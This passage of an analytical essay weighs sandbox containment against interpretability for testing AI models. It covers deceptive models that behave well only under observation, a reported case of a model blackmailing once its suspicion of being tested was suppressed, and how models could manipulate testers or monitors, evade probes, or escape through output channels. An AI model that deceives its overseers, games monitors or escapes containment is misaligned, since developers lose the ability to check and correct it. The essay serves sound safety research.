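|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Starting from a single 1 in an endless row of zeros, the rule gives 222, then 121, then 22122, then 10001. Each next row is easy to work out, but as far as anyone knows, the only way to get the thousandth row is to compute the rows before it. Changing one cell at the start can change everything that follows.

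Beckage and colleagues give three reasons why ecosystems behave like this. Nobody can list in advance which features of an environment will matter to a species, communities of species are very complex, and organisms can create conditions that did not exist before. Park thinks all three apply to an AI agent at work. The third is perhaps the most convincing, since an agent that writes software or makes deals with other agents changes the situation it must then respond to.

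The laboratory comparison is a good argument for containment, but a weaker one for preferring containment to inspection. Virologists inspect a virus, by sequencing its genome and viewing it under a microscope, as well as infecting cells with it. A virus also can't recognise that it is in a laboratory, so its effect on a cell culture is a fair guide to its effect on the same cells elsewhere. A model that can tell it is being tested might behave well only during tests.

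### How irreducible a model is

Machine learning plausibly resembles biology. Park quotes Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, who says its elegance is like that of biology rather than of mathematics or physics. But Olah has spent years interpreting networks, so he evidently doesn't think the resemblance makes the work hopeless.

It is less clear whether irreducibility follows. One commenter replying to Park objects that the concept turns a matter of degree into a yes-or-no property. Every science above fundamental physics relies on simplified models, which predict new situations well in chemistry and badly in ecology. Networks are complicated, like ecosystems, but experiments on them are very easy to reproduce, like experiments in chemistry. The same commenter doubts that anyone can tell in advance which of these fields interpretability will resemble. This seems right, so Park's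 second step can't settle much by itself. A developer needs to know how much work a particular prediction would take, and calling the system irreducible doesn't provide an estimate.

Another commenter thinks the argument proves too much, because people are at least as complex as neural networks, yet we predict one another usefully all the time by thinking about goals, habits and knowledge. Park agreed, and answered that his main point was how hard it is to identify somebody's intentions from access to their brain alone. That position is more defensible, but it is mostly a claim about how hard a particular measurement is, and it depends little on irreducibility.

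Park's third step is to run the agent in the exact environment where people will use it, or in a precise replica, but a sandbox is usually neither. If changing one cell can change the whole pattern, a small difference between the sandbox and the real world might also change a model's behaviour. Irreducibility therefore weakens the case for behavioural tests in a sandbox as well as for inspection.

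Park accepts that testers can't build every environment that matters. His example is a world where someone has broken RSA, a widely used method of encryption. Testers with roughly human abilities can't show a model a convincing version of that world, because they can't break RSA themselves. For unknown environments, he recommends simple models based on principles that are likely to hold anywhere, such as game theory, and simple measures such as limiting the actions an AI can take. He concedes that these models will give few predictions, most of them qualitative. So his argument favours containment where the environment is unknown, but it doesn't show that running a model in a box gives better evidence than inspecting the model's internals.

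### Whether coarse facts are enough

Testers usually want to know general facts about a model, such as whether it is deceptive or would try to escape, and rarely need to know its exact actions. Erik Jenner, an AI safety researcher, replied to Park that such facts might be easy to extract even when exact predictions are impossible. For example, someone who roughly understands how AlphaZero works can predict that it will win, even though nobody can tell which moves it will make without running it.

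The automaton supports Jenner's view. After a thousand steps, its pattern can't be more than 2,001 cells wide, because a cell affects only its immediate neighbours at each step. The pattern must also be symmetrical, because the rule and the starting row both are. Neither prediction requires computing any rows. Beckage and colleagues similarly concede that an ecologist who can't predict which tree will fill a particular gap in the canopy may still be able to predict the forest's overall mix of species fairly well.

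The dispute is then about whether "this model is deceptive" is more like the mix of species or more like the tree in the gap. The chess example doesn't help much here. In practice, people know that AlphaZero will win because it has won before, which is evidence from running it. Jenner imagines finding, inside a large network, a search through possible moves and a part that gives high values to winning positions, and guessing from these that the network plays well. Such a case would show that inspection can reveal coarse facts, but not that it takes less work than running the model.

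Jenner's example about deception is closer to what testers need. Researchers might find a computation that appears to check whether the model is still in a training sandbox, see that its result influences much of what the model does, change the result, and watch the model start scamming simulated people. Jenner called this unrealistically optimistic, and claimed only that Park's argument doesn't rule it out. He also asked how experiments alone could reveal a deceptive model, since testers would have to convince the model that it had a real opportunity to act against them, which is hard to do with a capable model.

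Park answers that deceptive intent may be a simple pattern in behaviour but a complicated one inside the network. He draws an analogy with evolution, which selects for leaving descendants but gave animals a drive for sex instead. In most past environments sex led to descendants, but birth control now lets people have sex without having children. Scientists learned about this mismatch almost entirely from behaviour. They still know very little about which genes produce the sex drive, and there are probably a great many, interacting with each other and with the environment. Park guesses that finding deceptive intent in a network's internals is at least as hard as finding those genes.

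The claim matters to the whole argument because, if true, it means that Jenner's coarse facts exist but inspection can't find them with reasonable effort. But the analogy is weak. A genome influences behaviour indirectly, by building a body over many years, while a network's weights and activations produce its next word directly, which makes them more like an adult's brain. The example also raises a problem for learning by running the model. Behaviour clearly revealed the difference between wanting sex and wanting descendants only once birth control was widely available, which for an AI would mean after it had entered the environment that worried the testers.

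Another commenter defends Park on different grounds, arguing that even a perfect detector of deceptive intent would miss harm that nobody intends, such as harm from long chains of interaction between an AI and the rest of the world. The point is fair, but it applies almost as much to short contained tests, since those chains would mostly occur outside the sandbox and after the test had ended.

### Brains and networks

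Park's main evidence that fine-grained understanding is out of reach is the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to build a causally accurate model of the brain. About a year after it began, almost a thousand neuroscientists boycotted it. Peter Dayan of University College London called the goal of a larger-scale simulation "radically premature". Park attributes the project's failure to irreducibility and considers the failure a warning to Anthropic, which planned to rely on interpreting large models in detail.

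Irreducibility doesn't explain the failure very well. An irreducible system can't be predicted by a shortcut, but a simulation built up from individual neurons tries to carry out all the intermediate steps, much as Park recommends for AI. Such a simulation needs accurate information about the neurons and their connections, which is very hard to get from a brain. AI developers already have the equivalent for their models. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who has also worked in neuroscience, suggested in his reply that the project may simply have suffered from bad management and hype, and warned against generalising from one famous failure.

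Millidge lists the advantages of studying a network rather than a brain. Researchers know the network's structure, training method and training data exactly. They can read every activation perfectly, alter any of them, and repeat the experiment on an identical copy. A neuroscientist may spend months training mice and then record only noisy signals from a tiny fraction of the relevant cells. Park had anticipated part of this reply and expected easier access to speed up progress only moderately. He later clarified that he thought there was some progress, but that it was too slow and AI capabilities were advancing much faster.

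His objection about speed is the stronger one because it doesn't depend on irreducibility, but it is also harder to judge. In August 2025, Potts described the pace of innovation in interpretability as incredible, but the abilities of AI models have grown quickly too. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Charbel-Raphaël, 2023) made a broader case against the field. The researcher Richard Ngo objected that this was the wrong way to reason about new science, since breakthroughs open up possibilities that people find very hard to imagine beforehand. Ngo's point is a good reason to keep funding the research, but it doesn't help a developer who has to test a model now with existing tools.

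### Inspecting before the run

Millidge accepts that inspection cannot entirely replace running the model, and he also wants test environments as secure as high-containment laboratories. He disagrees with Park about order and emphasis. He argues that running an advanced model is a dangerous way to get information, so researchers should learn as much as they can beforehand. Even crude inspection might rule out some obviously dangerous models. During the run, researchers should keep using interpretability tools to scan for deception or signs that the model has detected that it is in a simulation, and stop if they find either.

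Inspecting models before running them can prevent harm, a benefit that counting bits of evidence doesn't capture. Suppose again that 50 of a thousand models are concealing, and that a probe flags 80% of those and 2% of the rest. A developer who applies the probe before giving any model tools would hold back 40 concealing models and 19 harmless ones, and would run 10 concealing models instead of 50. Applying the probe after the run would yield the same evidence, but all 50 could already have done harm. If the probe caught only 20% of the concealing models, 40 would still run, and containment would have to handle nearly as many as it would without the probe.

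Millidge's proposal depends on how much researchers can learn before a run. He suggests applying interpretability tools directly to the weights or to separate components, and he hopes that a future system might be modular, with separate parts for modelling the world, planning and assigning value. Researchers could then study the planner closely and ignore most of the rest. Park agrees that such a design would help, but expects it to reduce capability too much. Today's language models have no such labelled parts, so for now inspection before a run mostly means running the network on fixed text without giving it tools. This doesn't require the containment of a laboratory for dangerous viruses, so the choice between inspecting and running is less stark than either man suggested in 2022.

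Park accepts using several layers of defence, provided each one does more good than harm. He doubts that interpretability always does, because he thinks a model could exploit the channel that carries the readings to the researchers.

### Repeating tests in a box

Park's conclusion also assumes that safe experiments would lead to safe models. Engineers usually make something safe by building it, seeing what goes wrong, fixing it and trying again. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) that if this iterative process works for AI, humanity will probably survive anyway, so people who want to reduce the risk should concentrate on the cases where it doesn't work.

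Wentworth debated the point with Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, in the comments on *How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?*, a 2022 post about containment. Wentworth would use a box, since it takes little effort, but thought it might only double a tiny chance of survival if the AI inside were capable and hostile. Cannell considered the box essential because it makes iteration possible, and compared it to the wind tunnels used to design aircraft. A third commenter objected that a plane that fails in a wind tunnel doesn't escape and crash.

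That objection concerns whether the box can contain the system, but Wentworth's main objection applies even to a perfect box. If testers can't see a problem in the system's behaviour, repeating the test safely won't fix it. The priority then is to widen the range of problems people can detect.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a developer trains a model, tests its behaviour, discards it if it fails, and starts again until one passes. Let g be the chance that an attempt produces a safe model, and h the chance that it produces a dangerous one that passes the test. If safe models always pass, the chance that the developer ends up with a dangerous model is

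h / (g + h)

With g at 10% and h at 2%, the chance that a model that passes is dangerous is about 17%, although only one attempt in fifty produces such a model. The other 88% of attempts fail visibly, and good containment lets the developer discard them without harm. But repeating the process does not change the ratio of h to g. An internal detector that caught 80% of the hidden failures, without flagging safe models, would cut the 17% to about 4%.

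Cannell agreed that developers need careful tests as well as iteration, and he proposed a kind of box for them that he calls a simbox. *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* proposes raising AI agents inside a simulated world and putting them in situations where their choices strongly affect other agents. Panels of people would watch and score them. Information would generally flow only out of the simulation, and the agents would not know that anyone was judging them. Cannell argued in the debate with Wentworth that an AI can't deceive people it doesn't believe exist. He thought even a cartoon or text world would work, because an agent that had never known anything else would have nothing to compare it with.

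This would answer Wentworth's point about deliberate concealment if anyone could arrange it, but it wouldn't reveal faults that appear only outside the simulation. Today's models also don't fit this description, because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including writing about AI tests. Cutting off a model's live internet access doesn't remove what it has already learned. An agent that knew nothing about humanity might be much safer to test, but it would be much less useful to a company that wants to sell an assistant.

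Millidge replied to Wentworth in *Creating worlds where iterative alignment succeeds* (2022). He accepts that iteration can fail, but argues that better boxes, better interpretability and better procedures would all improve its chances. He considers the alternative, getting alignment right at the first attempt without experiments, close to impossible, because scientists have hardly ever solved a major problem that way. He also says that the main arguments against iteration rely on a sudden jump in AI capability. This last point doesn't answer Wentworth, who told Cannell that his own essay was specifically about other ways iteration can fail.

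Millidge's practical suggestions are more useful, because they deal with a fault in iteration. If a dangerous model has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, and a developer tries 20 such models, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. Statisticians have the same problem when they make many comparisons. A standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of attempts. The developer would need a test that a dangerous model passes only 0.25% of the time, which would reduce the chance of at least one passing to about 5%. Millidge proposes a looser version for AI, in which models that have been through more rounds of adjustment get more scrutiny.

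He also suggests holding some interpretability tools back, never training against them, and abandoning the whole process if any of them detects a problem. Stopping is important because a developer who adjusts the model and tries again after each alarm is using the alarms to select a model, and may end up with one whose fault those tools can't detect. The rule would be expensive to follow because it would sometimes stop safe projects. With ten independent tools that each raise a false alarm 2% of the time, a project with a safe model would have about an 18% chance of having to stop. A company under commercial pressure would be tempted to find a reason to dismiss the alarm.

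*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, written by someone whose own proposal Wentworth had criticised, continues the dispute. It asks whether careful iteration could turn a fairly powerful AI that is more or less under control into one that fully accepts correction. Even so, it describes trying to build a superintelligence that way as reckless and likely to fail.

### What later experiments have tested

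Evidence since 2022 bears most on Park's claim that deceptive intent is too fine-grained to read. The J-lens detected traces of a planted aim as single words, so at least some signs of a hidden aim are not fine-grained, and the strong version of Park's claim looks wrong. The evidence doesn't rule out a weaker version, because the researchers using the J-lens knew what to look for, and finding a trace of an aim doesn't show when the model will act on it.

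Jenner's optimistic story has partly come true. Researchers exposed Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to blackmail by suppressing its suspicion that it was being tested, and, as Jenner had argued, they didn't need to predict its exact words to do so. But they learned about the blackmail by letting the altered model respond, so the result supports using inspection to aid experiments, not to replace them. The UK AI Security Institute's auditing game also gives Park some support, because the auditors' most effective method was further training, which is closer to experiment than to reading a network's internals.

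Park expected, with little argument, that the risks of running a model would be the easier ones to manage because people can understand the safeguards. In the incidents of 2026, companies understood the safeguards but still set them up wrongly. High-containment laboratories for AI may be the right goal, but the companies that test the models have not yet shown that they can run such laboratories reliably.

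Park's central premise remains untested. None of these experiments measured how much harder prediction becomes as models and their environments grow more complex, or whether it becomes so hard that inspection is no longer worth the effort. Cannell's idea of raising agents without knowledge of humanity also remains a proposal for advanced models.

To test Park's argument directly, researchers could take a set of models that nobody has yet observed in some new environment. One team would use internal readings to predict which models will misbehave there, and another would use contained behavioural tests. Both would record their predictions before anyone ran the models in the new environment. If the readings added nothing to the behavioural predictions, that would be good evidence for Park's view, and the evidence would be stronger if the gap between the two teams' accuracy widened with larger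 models. The new environment would have to be safe enough to run the models in, so the experiment could not cover the situations that worry people most.

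## The risk carried by each channel out of the sandbox

A test is useful only if its result reaches somebody outside the sandbox, and the model may be able to use the same route. In the 2022 post *How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?*, Peter Park and several co-authors follow the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy in treating every information channel as dual-use, meaning that whatever informs researchers about the model also gives the model a way to influence them. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.) They think social engineering, or manipulating people into helping an attacker past a safeguard, is probably the biggest danger with a capable AI in a sandbox.

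The post's main example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who tested the company's LaMDA chatbot and came to believe it was "a sweet kid". He made confidential information public, invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA, complained about Google to a member of the House Judiciary Committee, and lost his job. The post doesn't claim that LaMDA intended any of this. The case shows that text alone can lead a tester to break his employer's rules, but it is a single case, and LaMDA did not escape.

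The incidents of 2026 involved open or badly protected connections, and the published accounts don't describe any model talking a tester into helping. For current models, faulty barriers look like a more common problem than persuasion. But the incidents are only weak evidence about persuasion, because a model that finds an open connection doesn't need to persuade anyone.

### Benefit per bit and cost per bit

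Park and his co-authors would open a channel only if its expected scientific benefit exceeds the risk it adds. They compare the two per bit of information that passes through the channel. The post states the rule in words, but it is easy to write down. Let G be the expected information gain of a test, V the value of each bit gained, N the number of bits the channel carries, and c the risk added by each of those bits. The test is worth running if

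V · G / N > c

The cost c rises with the model's ability to manipulate people and falls as the box gets more secure. In a comment on Marius Hobbhahn's *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability*, Park says that an interpretability tool will help the model more than the researchers when the tool yields little information per bit, the model is very capable and the box is poorly secured.

The rule leads to an order of tests. The developer first trains the model in a secure box, then runs:

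1. automated tests that report a single figure, such as a percentage;
2. experiments with more output, which look for very specific signs of misalignment;
3. coarse interpretability tools, for a rough check of the model's goals and values;
4. finer interpretability tools, for signs of deception.

If a model fails at any stage, the developer retrains or shelves it. If it passes every stage, the developer can release it or keep testing it in the sandbox. Park and his co-authors strongly recommend keeping it in the sandbox until alignment research makes a breakthrough. Their order of stages is nearly the reverse of Beren Millidge's advice to inspect a model as much as possible before running it.

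They conclude that with a sufficiently capable model, developers may do better to remove an interpretability tool or a researcher than to add one, a result they call counterintuitive. Each extra person who reads the output is another person the model could manipulate. With weak models they recommend adding channels, because these add little risk and may reveal patterns that also hold in stronger models.

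How far to follow this advice depends on what happens to a model if the channel stays closed. In the earlier example, 50 of a thousand models are concealing, and a probe flags 40 of the 50. Suppose that commercial pressure gives each model a 10% chance of release unless the probe flags it. About five concealing models would then be released without the probe, compared with about one if it is used. If an escape is as harmful as a release, the probe is worth using as long as it helps fewer than about four of the 50 concealing models (8%) to escape.

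If the developer will release every model, the probe can't increase the number of dangerous models that get out, although it might let some out sooner. If the developer will never release any, each model that escapes because of the probe would otherwise have stayed contained. The post assumes that release will happen within a finite time, which weakens its case for removing tools.

Nobody has a good estimate of c. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, report that in informal games where one person plays a boxed AI and tries to persuade another to let it out, the AI player succeeded surprisingly often. Park and his co-authors propose a scored version of the game. The person playing the researcher would open channels to get answers to scientific questions, earning points for correct answers and losing many points if the AI escaped. A team of experts in persuasion would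 play the AI. People could then compare boxes by their average scores over many games, at least against human persuaders. Park and his co-authors admit that either side of the rule would be hard to estimate for a real model.

### What a channel can carry

A channel's capacity is the greatest number of bits it can carry per use. If it can deliver n different messages without error, its capacity is log₂ n bits. So a yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit, a choice among four options at most 2 bits, and a whole-number percentage from 0 to 100 at most about 6.7 bits, because it has 101 possible values.

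A page of English has about 3,000 characters. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in the 1950s that ordinary English carries roughly one bit per character, because much of each word is predictable from what came before. A page therefore carries about 3,000 bits. If the model can send any sequence of letters and spaces, including gibberish, a page can carry about 14,000 bits.

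Bits carried measure how many different messages the model could send, while bits of evidence measure how much the message that arrives should change someone's beliefs. A long, charming letter from a model carries thousands of bits but may contain almost no evidence about the model's aims.

A test's expected information gain equals the uncertainty about its result beforehand, minus the uncertainty that would remain for someone who already knew the truth about the model. The gain therefore can't exceed the uncertainty about the result, which is at most log₂ n bits for a test with n possible results. It also can't exceed the uncertainty about the question the test is meant to answer. A developer who thinks there is a 5% chance that a model is concealing something has only 0.29 bits of uncertainty to remove, however much text the model produces.

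| Output | Bits carried, at most | Gain about concealment, at most | Gain per bit carried, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Choice of four | 2 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Whole percentage | 6.7 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Page of English | 3,000 | 0.29 | 0.0001 |

A single result can still shift the odds by more bits than the channel carries, because the limit applies to the average gain. The probe in the earlier example sends one bit, flag or no flag, and a flag is 5.3 bits of evidence for concealment. But the probe flags only about 6% of models, and its average gain is 0.15 bits.

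The table supports starting with summary figures and shows how much information an interpretability channel can carry. If a tool like the J-lens lists the 25 strongest words from a vocabulary of 100,000, each list can carry up to about 415 bits. A researcher who reads the lists for 100 positions in ten layers could receive 415,000 bits, the amount of information in 138 pages of English.

But these figures concern one yes-or-no question. Researchers also want to know why a model failed a test and how to fix it, which a percentage doesn't show. Someone has to build the automated test and establish that it works, which usually means reading a lot of model output. Most of that output can come from weaker models, as the post suggests, but then researchers have to assume that the test still works on a stronger one.

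### Restricted answers

Researchers were discussing limits on outputs well before today's language models. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) analysed the "Oracle AI", which only answers questions, and found considerable challenges even in this narrow design. The main one is that answering is itself a way of acting on the world, so an oracle might bribe or blackmail its users, pretend to be benevolent, or give answers whose effects eventually lead to its release.

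In Armstrong and O'Rourke's simple model of this problem, the oracle chooses one output from a list. They assume the worst case, in which at least one output leads to its escape. The oracle chooses such an output because escape brings it the highest possible reward. Their low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from answers that people have already judged safe. With 5 bits there are 32 possible answers, few enough for people to consider each one in advance, which would be impossible for the roughly 2³⁰⁰⁰ possible pages of English.

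Another way to build the list is to estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones. On this view, risk stays near zero up to some length and then jumps, so the risk another bit adds depends on how many the researchers have already received. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of a question with 1,024 possible answers, where people trust messages of up to 5 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. Each half would be safe alone, but the two oracles could send the halves of a dangerous 10-bit message.

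Their remedy is to check and reward the first half before asking for the second. They also require each oracle to care only about the reward for its next answer, because an oracle with longer-term aims could spread a dangerous message over many safe-looking replies. Developers who run many small tests therefore need to limit the total output as well as the output of each test, since three thousand yes-or-no answers carry as much information as a page of text.

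A small answer list limits how many bits a model can use to persuade people, but the harm from even one wrong bit depends on the decision that follows from it. Armstrong and O'Rourke think a bare "yes" or "no" is highly unlikely to lead to an oracle's release, which is plausible if the question is about the weather. In safety testing, the question may be whether the model is safe to release, and then a false "yes" or a false pass on an automated test could be enough.

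The other design in the paper allows answers of any length and removes the motive to manipulate instead. The counterfactual oracle predicts some quantity F, such as a share price. Usually the system shuts down with no reward before anyone reads its answer o. Occasionally an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone, and an automated system later scores it against the real value. The reward is

R = I · S(F, o)

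where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is a scoring rule that rewards honest predictions most. An answer written to manipulate readers earns nothing, because the oracle gets a reward only when there are no readers.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Published predictions were partly self-fulfilling. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. The network learned only from its hidden predictions, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published ones. This confirms that the network learned to predict what would happen if nobody saw its answers. The experiment doesn't test resistance to manipulation, because the network had no way to escape and no aim other than predicting profits.

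The design works only if the AI cares about nothing except the reward its designers defined, and this assumption is the main problem for a model that may be concealing something. Such a model might give up some of that reward to send a message that people will probably read. The design also needs a question whose answer a machine can score later, and nobody has a machine that can score answers to "Is this model concealing something?"

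### Words the model chooses and readings it does not

Park and his co-authors concede that the number of bits is a crude measure of risk. The same amount of information is less dangerous if researchers go through it slowly, because people judge better when they have time to think. They suggest time delays and group decisions for important steps. They also note that a model might be able to hide its intent in some channels but not in others.

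In his reply to Park, Millidge accepts that a model might exploit the channel that carries interpretability readings, but thinks this is much harder than communicating through its ordinary behaviour, because the model probably doesn't know which tools researchers are using. A channel's capacity depends on how many different messages the sender can choose between, so a model that can't control the readings can send little through them, however much data the researchers see. The 138 pages in the J-lens example are therefore an upper limit, and a model may be able to deliberately send far less.

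Some evidence supports him. GPT-6 Astra can often control its written chain of thought, while the J-lens picked up an objection that Claude Sonnet 4.5 left out of its text. But Sonnet had no reason to hide the objection from the lens, so this doesn't show how well a model could hide one if it tried.

Interpretability readings can help a model persuade people even if the model doesn't control the readings. Testers would normally distrust a boxed model that offered a cure for a disease in exchange for internet access. If a trusted probe indicated that the offer was sincere, the testers would find it harder to refuse.

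### Keeping the methods secret

In reply to Millidge, Park said he would be much more optimistic about interpretability if the model didn't know the researchers' plans. If a model has learned from published safety research that a particular sign will get it shut down, it has a reason to suppress that sign. He wants researchers to keep inspection plans off the internet, filter them out of training data, and prevent the model from examining its own internal data.

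Models do absorb such material. Anthropic reported in 2025 that an early version of Claude 4 sometimes mentioned invented details from published experiments on misaligned AI, including a fictional chicken company supposedly involved in its training. But repeating a detail is much easier than controlling an activation, so the report is not evidence that the model could mislead a probe.

Park's proposal met several objections. A commenter on *AI Can Exploit Safety Plans Posted on the Internet* expected that almost any AI that could do serious damage with the plans could do it without them. The commenter also thought secrecy would drastically reduce the field's effectiveness by making it harder for researchers to coordinate and for newcomers to join. Park replied that the question was whether open discussion produces enough extra plans to make up for the lost secrecy. Another commenter told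 Park that an AI that wants to be aligned might benefit from reading the plans. Which objection matters more depends on how likely one thinks a model is to be hostile.

Hobbhahn favours selective secrecy for a different reason. He argues that most interpretability research has a "defender's advantage", meaning that it helps alignment more than it helps companies build stronger models, much as research on walls helps defenders more than attackers. He suggests sharing the exceptions only with a small group. His argument doesn't address Park's concern about what the model itself learns, but both are reasons for a laboratory to withhold some results.

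Keeping a whole method secret probably does more harm than good, because outsiders couldn't check how often it misses something, and much of the work is already public. But a developer can keep the details for a particular model secret, as cryptographers publish an encryption method and hide the key. Researchers fit a probe to a model's activations after the model is trained, so the probe's direction can't have been in that model's training data. The model could know that probes exist without knowing which direction, layer or moments the researchers are watching.

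This protection fails if the developer later trains the model against the probe or lets the model work as an agent on the computers that store the probe. Anyone with the model's weights can compute the directions using a published method like the J-lens, so Park's third measure is the most important of the three. That measure is also getting harder to follow in laboratories that use their models to help with AI research.

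### When AI systems read the outputs first

The 2022 post is mainly about people reading a model's output, but in large tests another AI system now usually reads it first. OpenAI's monitor, for example, rated Astra's actions in 54,218 simulated coding tasks. If a monitor sends people one yes-or-no verdict per task, they receive at most 54,218 bits, or about 18 pages, however long the transcripts are. The verdicts can't contain more information about the tested model than the transcripts did, but they might contain most of what matters.

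The model can then try to manipulate the monitor instead. A monitor is in some ways a safer target than a person. The developer can restrict it to a fixed list of verdicts, erase its memory after each transcript, and test it on thousands of manipulative texts beforehand. If it can only send verdicts, a manipulated monitor can't release the model from the sandbox itself. But it can still approve a dangerous model, and a text that fools one copy will probably fool the others.

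Monitors that write explanations reopen a wide channel out of the sandbox, and some of what they write doesn't come from the tested model. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that tools for turning activations into text may report that a model was reasoning about being evaluated when the activation encodes no such reasoning. Such a report gives researchers more to read without adding evidence. A developer could instead have the tool choose from a short list of findings, which would limit invented detail but could hide a finding that nobody had thought to list.

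People usually still read the transcripts that a monitor flags, which concentrates their exposure on the most dangerous models. If a monitor has the same error rates as the probe in the earlier example, and each of the thousand models produces a ten-page transcript, reading everything would mean reading 10,000 pages, 500 of them from concealing models. Reading only the 59 flagged transcripts would mean reading 590 pages, 400 of them from concealing models. The readers would avoid 94% of the text but only 20% of the text that might be manipulative. They would at least know that each transcript is suspect, which Lemoine did not. A model could also misbehave slightly to get flagged and reach a human reader, so a flag should stop the run before anyone starts reading.

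## How the layers combine and when they fail together

Stopping a run as soon as a monitor flags it makes two safeguards depend on each other, because the monitor has to notice the problem and the barriers have to hold until the run ends. Engineers call this defence in depth, which means using several protections so that safety can survive if some fail. Nuclear power stations, for example, combine reliable equipment with surveillance and emergency plans. The psychologist James Reason compared the protections to slices of Swiss cheese. The holes in each slice are the conditions under which that protection fails, and an accident normally happens only when the holes line up.

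How much protection each extra layer adds depends on whether the layers fail independently, meaning that one layer's failure doesn't change the probability that another fails. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, calculate the two extremes. If ten techniques each failed 10% of the time and their failures were independent, all ten would fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always failed in the same cases, all ten would fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them would add no protection.

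### What a common cause does to the joint failure rate

Most real safeguards are only partly independent, because a common cause sometimes disables two of them at once. In an invented example, a laboratory's containment fails in 1% of dangerous cases and its inspection misses 20% of them. If the failures are independent, both layers fail in 0.2% of dangerous cases, or one in 500.

Now add a common cause that disables both layers in 0.5% of cases, and keep the separate rates at 1% and 20%. The joint rate becomes

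P(both fail) = q + (1 − q) · a · b

where q is the probability of the common cause, and a and b are the rates at which containment and inspection fail without it. To keep the separate rates unchanged, a has to be about 0.5% and b about 19.6%. The joint rate is then about 0.6%, or one in 167.

| Situation | Containment fails | Inspection misses | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 1% | 20% | 0.20% |
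| Common cause in 0.5% of cases | 1% | 20% | 0.60% |
| Same common cause, better inspection | 1% | 10% | 0.55% |
| Common cause in 0.25% of cases | 1% | 20% | 0.40% |

When a common cause can make both containment and interpretability fail, better inspection of ordinary cases reduces joint failures very little, because most of them occur when that cause is present. Halving the probability of the common cause reduces them much more.

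A laboratory that tested each layer separately would not notice a common cause of failure, since it would measure a 1% failure rate for containment and 20% for inspection either way. The correlation between the two failures is only about 0.1, but that is enough to triple the rate at which both layers fail together. Once containment has failed, inspection misses about two in ten breaches if the layers are independent and about six in ten if they share the common cause. Laboratories can therefore learn a lot by having attackers break containment on purpose and checking how many of the breaches inspection catches. But the exercise can reveal only the common causes it reproduces, so a carefully planned one won't reveal failures caused by haste.

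Dependence between the layers can also help the laboratory. If most escapes from containment follow many failed attempts, a monitor may catch nearly all of them, and the joint failure rate would be below 0.2%. A mediocre second layer that works where the existing layer fails can therefore be a better choice than an excellent one that fails in the same places.

### Comparing techniques by what defeats them

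Dung and Mai make the same recommendation about alignment research, and they tried to work out which techniques share weaknesses. They ran no experiments. They took seven techniques for making a model itself safe, and used arguments and published results to judge whether each could fail under seven conditions:

1. Developers are unwilling or unable to pay what the technique costs, in money or in performance.
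2. AI capability becomes extremely high, or jumps suddenly.
3. Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
4. AI systems collude with one another.
5. Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
6. Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it.
7. Models generalise from alignment training in dangerous ways.

| Technique | How it is meant to work | Conditions that defeat it |
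|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's outputs, and training favours the ones they prefer | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another AI rates the outputs using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue and a person picks the winner | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find concepts in a model's activations and alter them | 2 |
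| Iterated amplification | A person splits tasks among weaker AIs, and a stronger AI learns from the results | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1, and 2 unclear |

Every condition that defeats human feedback also defeats AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation. These three are the cheap techniques, but a developer who combines them has far less protection than three independent techniques would provide. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of the conditions, but Dung and Mai doubt that private companies would pay for them and risk falling behind. Representation engineering and debate are vulnerable to different conditions, though both are vulnerable to dangerous generalisation, as is every technique except Scientist AI. Dung and Mai want more research on combining representation engineering with debate, although nobody yet knows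 whether debate works in practice.

These judgements are too rough to yield a joint failure rate. A technique counts as vulnerable if a condition gives it a non-negligible chance of failing, which might be 2% or 90%. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and their text and table sometimes disagree. For example, they write in the text that deception and collusion could defeat iterated amplification, but in the table they mark it as vulnerable to neither.

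Dung and Mai left out containment, monitoring and safety tests, but containment is easy to add to their analysis. An airgap works equally well whether the model is pretending to be aligned, misbehaves widely or has generalised badly. Containment can fail if the model is highly capable, if containment costs too much, or possibly if agents cooperate across a barrier. Representation engineering, the study's example of interpretability, can fail if the model starts pretending to be aligned early or generalises dangerously. On paper, the two share no weaknesses, which is a good argument for using them together.

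The argument has two weaknesses. First, Dung and Mai expect representation engineering to keep working on arbitrarily capable systems, which seems too optimistic. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay on catching misaligned models, says that a model much better than people at reasoning about AI safety might evade detectors in ways that no human test could have revealed. Second, the seven conditions omit ordinary faults like a misconfigured service, and such faults caused most of the damage in 2026.

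### Causes that containment, behavioural tests and inspection share

Each layer has weaknesses. An open connection, an unknown flaw or a gullible staff member can defeat containment. Behavioural tests fail when the model behaves well because it expects to be observed, and inspection fails when the model represents its aim in a form the method can't read. The causes of failure below are more worrying because they affect several layers at once.

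| Cause | Containment | Behavioural tests | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
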